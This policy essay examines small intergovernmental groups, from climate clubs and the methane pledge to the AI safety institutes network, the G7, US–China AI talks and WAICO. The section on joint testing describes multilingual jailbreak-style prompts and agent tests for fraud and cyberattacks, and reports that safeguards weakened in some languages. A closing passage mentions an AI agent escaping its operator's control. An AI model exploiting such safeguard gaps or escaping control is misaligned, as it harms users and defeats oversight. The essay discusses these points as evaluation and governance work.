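Weischer, Morgan and Patel reviewed more than a dozen small groups working outside the climate conferences in *Climate Clubs* (2012) and found that their results were modest. Most were places for governments to talk or share knowledge about particular technologies. Few offered members a benefit that outsiders could not get, so countries had little reason to cut emissions further than they had already planned. None had anything like the tariff in Nordhaus's model, which would give countries such a reason.

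Members of a later initiative, the Global Methane Pledge, promise to work together to cut human-caused methane emissions by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from gas wells, coal mines, landfills and cattle. The United States and the European Union began recruiting countries in 2021, and more than 100 had joined by the launch at the Glasgow climate conference that November. About 160 countries have now joined, but China, India and Russia have not. The pledge does not set targets for individual countries.

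In late 2025, the UN Environment Programme reported that methane emissions were still rising. If governments carried out all the national plans they had submitted, emissions would fall by about 8% by 2030, roughly a quarter of the promised cut. The methane pledge began with two powerful sponsors and a narrow subject, but its members have still shown the weak follow-through that critics expect of large forums. It gained members quickly partly because joining required little of them.

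A technical service that supports the pledge has done somewhat better. The same UN agency uses satellites to find large methane leaks and alerts the government and company responsible. The share of alerts that received a response rose from 1% to 12% in about a year. Most alerts still went unanswered, but each identifies a leak for a particular operator to repair, whereas no operator is responsible for the 30% goal.

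### Governments that test models together

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study how to test them better. Leaders at the Seoul summit agreed to link their institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The network's most concrete work has been three joint testing exercises, and it does not negotiate declarations about AI in general.

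| Date | Systems | What the members tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One large open-weight model from Meta | General knowledge, accuracy when answering from a supplied text, and ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | AI agents built on open and closed models | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

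The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise and found that slight differences in method could change a model's results. This matters for the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, because they are of little use if two institutes can test the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed one.

If an AI agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a test computer on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. An institute that allows ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of recording at least one success. Neither institute has made a mistake, but a government that saw only the results might think the agents had different abilities. In the July 2025 exercise, the members therefore concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on how well particular agents performed.

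Singapore's institute led the exercise on languages, which the network describes in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Participants tested the two models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. These covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The languages ranged from English, French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers.

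The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader was not always reliable, which is a serious problem for testing models cheaply in many languages. Participants also concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture. A literal translation may turn a dangerous request into a strange one, so a model's refusal would be weak evidence about its safeguards.

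Wider membership added technical content here. The members tested the same hazards that an English-speaking group would have tested, but the additional languages revealed failures that tests in English would miss. Kenya was the only African member, and Kiswahili was one of the ten languages. An American and British partnership could have hired translators, but it would have had less reason to choose Kiswahili and fewer colleagues able to judge the answers. The benefit came from adding a few participants with relevant knowledge and a task to do, so another 60 members would not necessarily have added as much.

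In December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names might signal a lower priority for severe risks, although the exercise on fraud and cyberattacks addressed hazards more directly than the first one had. The report on the language exercise lists every founding member except the United States as a participant, which is a clearer warning sign.

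The American centre remains active at home. According to Tanner and colleagues, it announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements give it access that most other institutes lack, but don't require it to share results with the network. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access to models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't directly mention testing and puts the Treasury and security agencies in charge.

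### The G7 leaders and AI executives in Evian

France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. It was only the second formal session between G7 leaders and company representatives at a summit, after a 2011 meeting on the internet, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026). The Evian meeting should have produced technical work on frontier risks if small numbers and direct access to developers were enough to do so.

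Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders and executives discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure at a working lunch. The summit's other AI discussions centred on child safety, supply chains and how to share information about incidents. Leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting minors online that calls for age-appropriate chatbots and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. That declaration addresses specific hazards, so the summit made some progress on the wider reading of the technical agenda.

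The leaders did less to continue the G7's own work on advanced systems. Its Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, includes a framework in which companies report how they manage AI risks. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts did not mention the process. Evidently, a group of seven can fail to carry work from one meeting to the next, just as a large summit can.

Kirton is more optimistic about follow-through. The G7 Research Group, which Kirton directs, puts members' compliance with the G7's AI and quantum commitments at 74% overall, and at 91% for the AI, quantum and digital commitments made at the 2025 summit. But high compliance is a good sign only if the commitments were demanding. A government can keep a promise to discuss incident reporting in a single meeting, but reporting every serious incident within a day would require staff, rules and companies'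 cooperation.

The allies also had a dispute over access to AI models. Kirton reports that a few days before the summit, President Trump signed an order barring people in other countries, including G7 members, from the latest American models. Belonging to a small group with shared values did not guarantee members access to the systems whose risks they were discussing.

Other small groups have focused on supply or access. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit. The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission has about 44 members, including presidents and technology executives, and prioritizes the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Neither group was designed to measure or reduce the hazards of frontier models.

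### The United States and China

The smallest possible forum on frontier AI would contain only the United States and China. Their first official talks on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), China specialist Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome.

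Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments then went more than two years without official AI talks. A forum with only two members can stop entirely when one of them loses interest.

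Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The first took place in September, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month, the two presidents agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence.

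The plans for November were more technical. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen, the main result Bessent described was an agreement between Trump and Xi that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

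This addressed a subject that the UN dialogue's mandate excludes, so a small group can fill a gap left by a universal forum. It also extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which could mean very different things to an officer using AI to choose targets. Neither phrase makes clear whether a person who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour counts as being involved.

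Specialists outside government have kept talking for longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. One participant, David Edelman, told Brookings that it rests on mutual interest rather than trust, and that both countries worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for biological attacks or hacking. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrower work, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises and agreement on terms. The official talks could take up the same work. Agreeing on terms would be a sensible start, since the official channel has no definition of an incident.

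### China's open organisation

China is also building an institution with the opposite membership rule. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Belarus, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Fudan University (2026) reports that seven, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed on a single day at the end of July.

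WAICO thus began with about as many members as the Bletchley summit had, but with a very different purpose. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and documents. They scored how much each one emphasises several principles, then subtracted the scores for rights and safety from those for sovereignty, development and openness. A positive result means that sovereignty, development and openness outweigh rights and safety.

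| Body or document | Who may join or take part | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Any state | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | A club of emerging economies | +2.0 |
| African Union AI strategy | African states | +1.5 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0 |
| Bletchley summit | Invited states | −1.0 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 members | −1.5 |

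Across the 15 cases, the founders' aims predict the score better than the entry rule does. Higher scores mean less attention to safety, and the four cases open to every state average +1.1, while the other 11 average −0.5. But the BRICS statement scores as high as WAICO despite its limited membership, and the UN bodies, which are open to every state, score much lower than WAICO, which is also open to every state.

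The index also subtracts safety from development, so a body that works hard on both scores the same as one that ignores both. In its founding agreement, WAICO promises to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and the Chinese action plan behind it lists safety and controllability among its principles. Whether that leads to technical work will depend on staff, money and procedures. In June, Guey and colleagues gave the proposal one point out of five for having these in place. The signing added a founding agreement and a list of members, but SESEC reports that the organisation is still settling its leadership and governance.

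### A core group for the AI summits

The proposed two-track model would give the summit series a small group and a large one. In their original memo, Velasco and colleagues suggest that Track 1 cover the governance and safety of the most advanced AI. Track 2 would bring in more countries to discuss how AI could serve the public. Any political declaration would concentrate on Track 1, so inviting more participants would not by itself change the main negotiation.

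The proposed core has 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. A country's AI regulations could count towards entry as well as its capabilities, and the criteria would be reviewed periodically. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers.

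The core would set its own agenda under a multi-year plan, and the host would choose the subjects for Track 2. Core members would select each host two years ahead, and the previous, current and next hosts would work together. Technical and ministerial meetings between summits would check progress on earlier promises. These arrangements would make it harder for a plan to disappear, as the plan for risk thresholds did in Paris, though each host would keep the final say over its summit's results.

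In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco makes a related proposal to align the summits closely with the safety institutes' work, for instance by helping the institutes develop shared evaluation methods. Velasco points out that senior officials and executives cannot attend every AI event, so they will skip a summit that offers nothing distinct. The memo notes that China, which does not belong to the institutes' network, might feel excluded by this plan.

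In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues renewed the case for two tracks, saying that growing public engagement should not take away from sustained work on frontier AI. They again called for a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings to complement the summits. After 18 months and two much larger summits, the organisers had still not adopted the main parts of the plan.

### Legitimacy, exclusion and rivalry

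At WAICO's launch, UN secretary-general António Guterres rejected governing AI through "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). People everywhere will live with the consequences if a frontier model causes a disaster, so they have a reasonable claim to influence the rules. Supporters of a core group can answer that its members would mainly be restricting themselves, and that a state doesn't need other countries' permission to regulate a dangerous developer it hosts.

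That answer works for rules about training and testing frontier models but is weaker for decisions that shift risks onto others. The core might decide that a model is safe enough to release because its safeguards work in English and Mandarin. It might also restrict access to a model that other countries need to find flaws in their own software. Countries outside the core would then face a risk or disadvantage that they had no chance to discuss.

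The proposed list includes no African or Latin American country, while the EU and five of its member states take six of the 16 places. Kenya is the only founding member of the institutes' network that is missing. Criteria based on computing power and famous laboratories would therefore exclude a country that has already taken part in technical tests. It would be better to award some of the seats to countries that can contribute evidence about a hazard on the agenda.

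If the core group discusses risks and the wider group discusses only benefits, there is also no obvious place for hazards that appear when people use AI. The core group could handle them, but many of the countries where they occur would not be members. It would be better to divide the work by task, so that a few states negotiate duties for developers while a wider group tests the resulting safeguards and reports failures.

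Rivalry within the core group may be harder to fix than exclusion from it. In the simple model of consensus, the expected strictness of a rule is 0.01 for 88 states, 0.06 for a group of 16, and 0.33 for the United States and China alone. The model assumes that each state cares only about how strict the rule is, but the two leading powers also care about who gains from it. A test method might reveal how a developer built its AI model, and a pause might let a competitor catch up.

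In 2026, a source told ThePrint that Washington wanted to raise alleged Chinese distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model) and was worried about a future Chinese model capable of cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent described America's lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that sees its lead as a safety measure will be reluctant to slow down or share its best tests.

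The United States and China can still cooperate where secrecy offers little advantage, such as by agreeing on what counts as an incident or warning each other that an AI agent has escaped its operator's control. A larger core group might even help, because Singapore or South Korea could propose a test that neither rival would accept from the other.

### What the productive groups had in common

The groups that produced technical results worked on narrow questions. The institutes studied how safeguards perform in ten languages, while the leaders in Evian discussed children, supply chains and infrastructure. The ITU's study groups and the ozone treaty's technical committees, which serve organisations with nearly universal membership, have also produced technical results on narrow questions.

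They also had people with the technical skills to do the work. Governments neglected this in Geneva in 2024, when specialists on one side faced diplomats on the other. A meeting without technical staff is unlikely to produce a test, but such staff cannot replace political authority, since they may design a test that no government is willing to use.

Deadlines helped when a particular group was responsible for meeting them. The institutes completed exercises in time for their first meeting and for the Paris summit. Ministers in Seoul aimed to have their risk thresholds ready by the same summit, but no standing body was responsible for delivering them. The methane pledge's 2030 deadline is similarly weak because no member is responsible for a stated share of the cut.

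Finally, the successful groups could bring their work back to a wider forum. Evensen's experts could pass their draft to committee chairs, who put it before the whole law of the sea conference. The institutes published their methods, so governments outside the network can repeat the tests, but no summit is obliged to discuss the results. The two-track model would need a firmer connection. For example, a rule could require the core to present each proposed test to the wider group, which would then have six months to try it in other languages and report where it fails.

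These cases cannot show that the four features cause success, because governments that already want a result are more likely to send experts and accept a deadline, and only a few of these groups have existed long enough to judge. Still, a host could adopt all four features without expelling anyone. Switzerland could ask the institutes and a few other countries to prepare one test of a dangerous capability for the June 2027 summit, then put the results on the agenda for every delegation.
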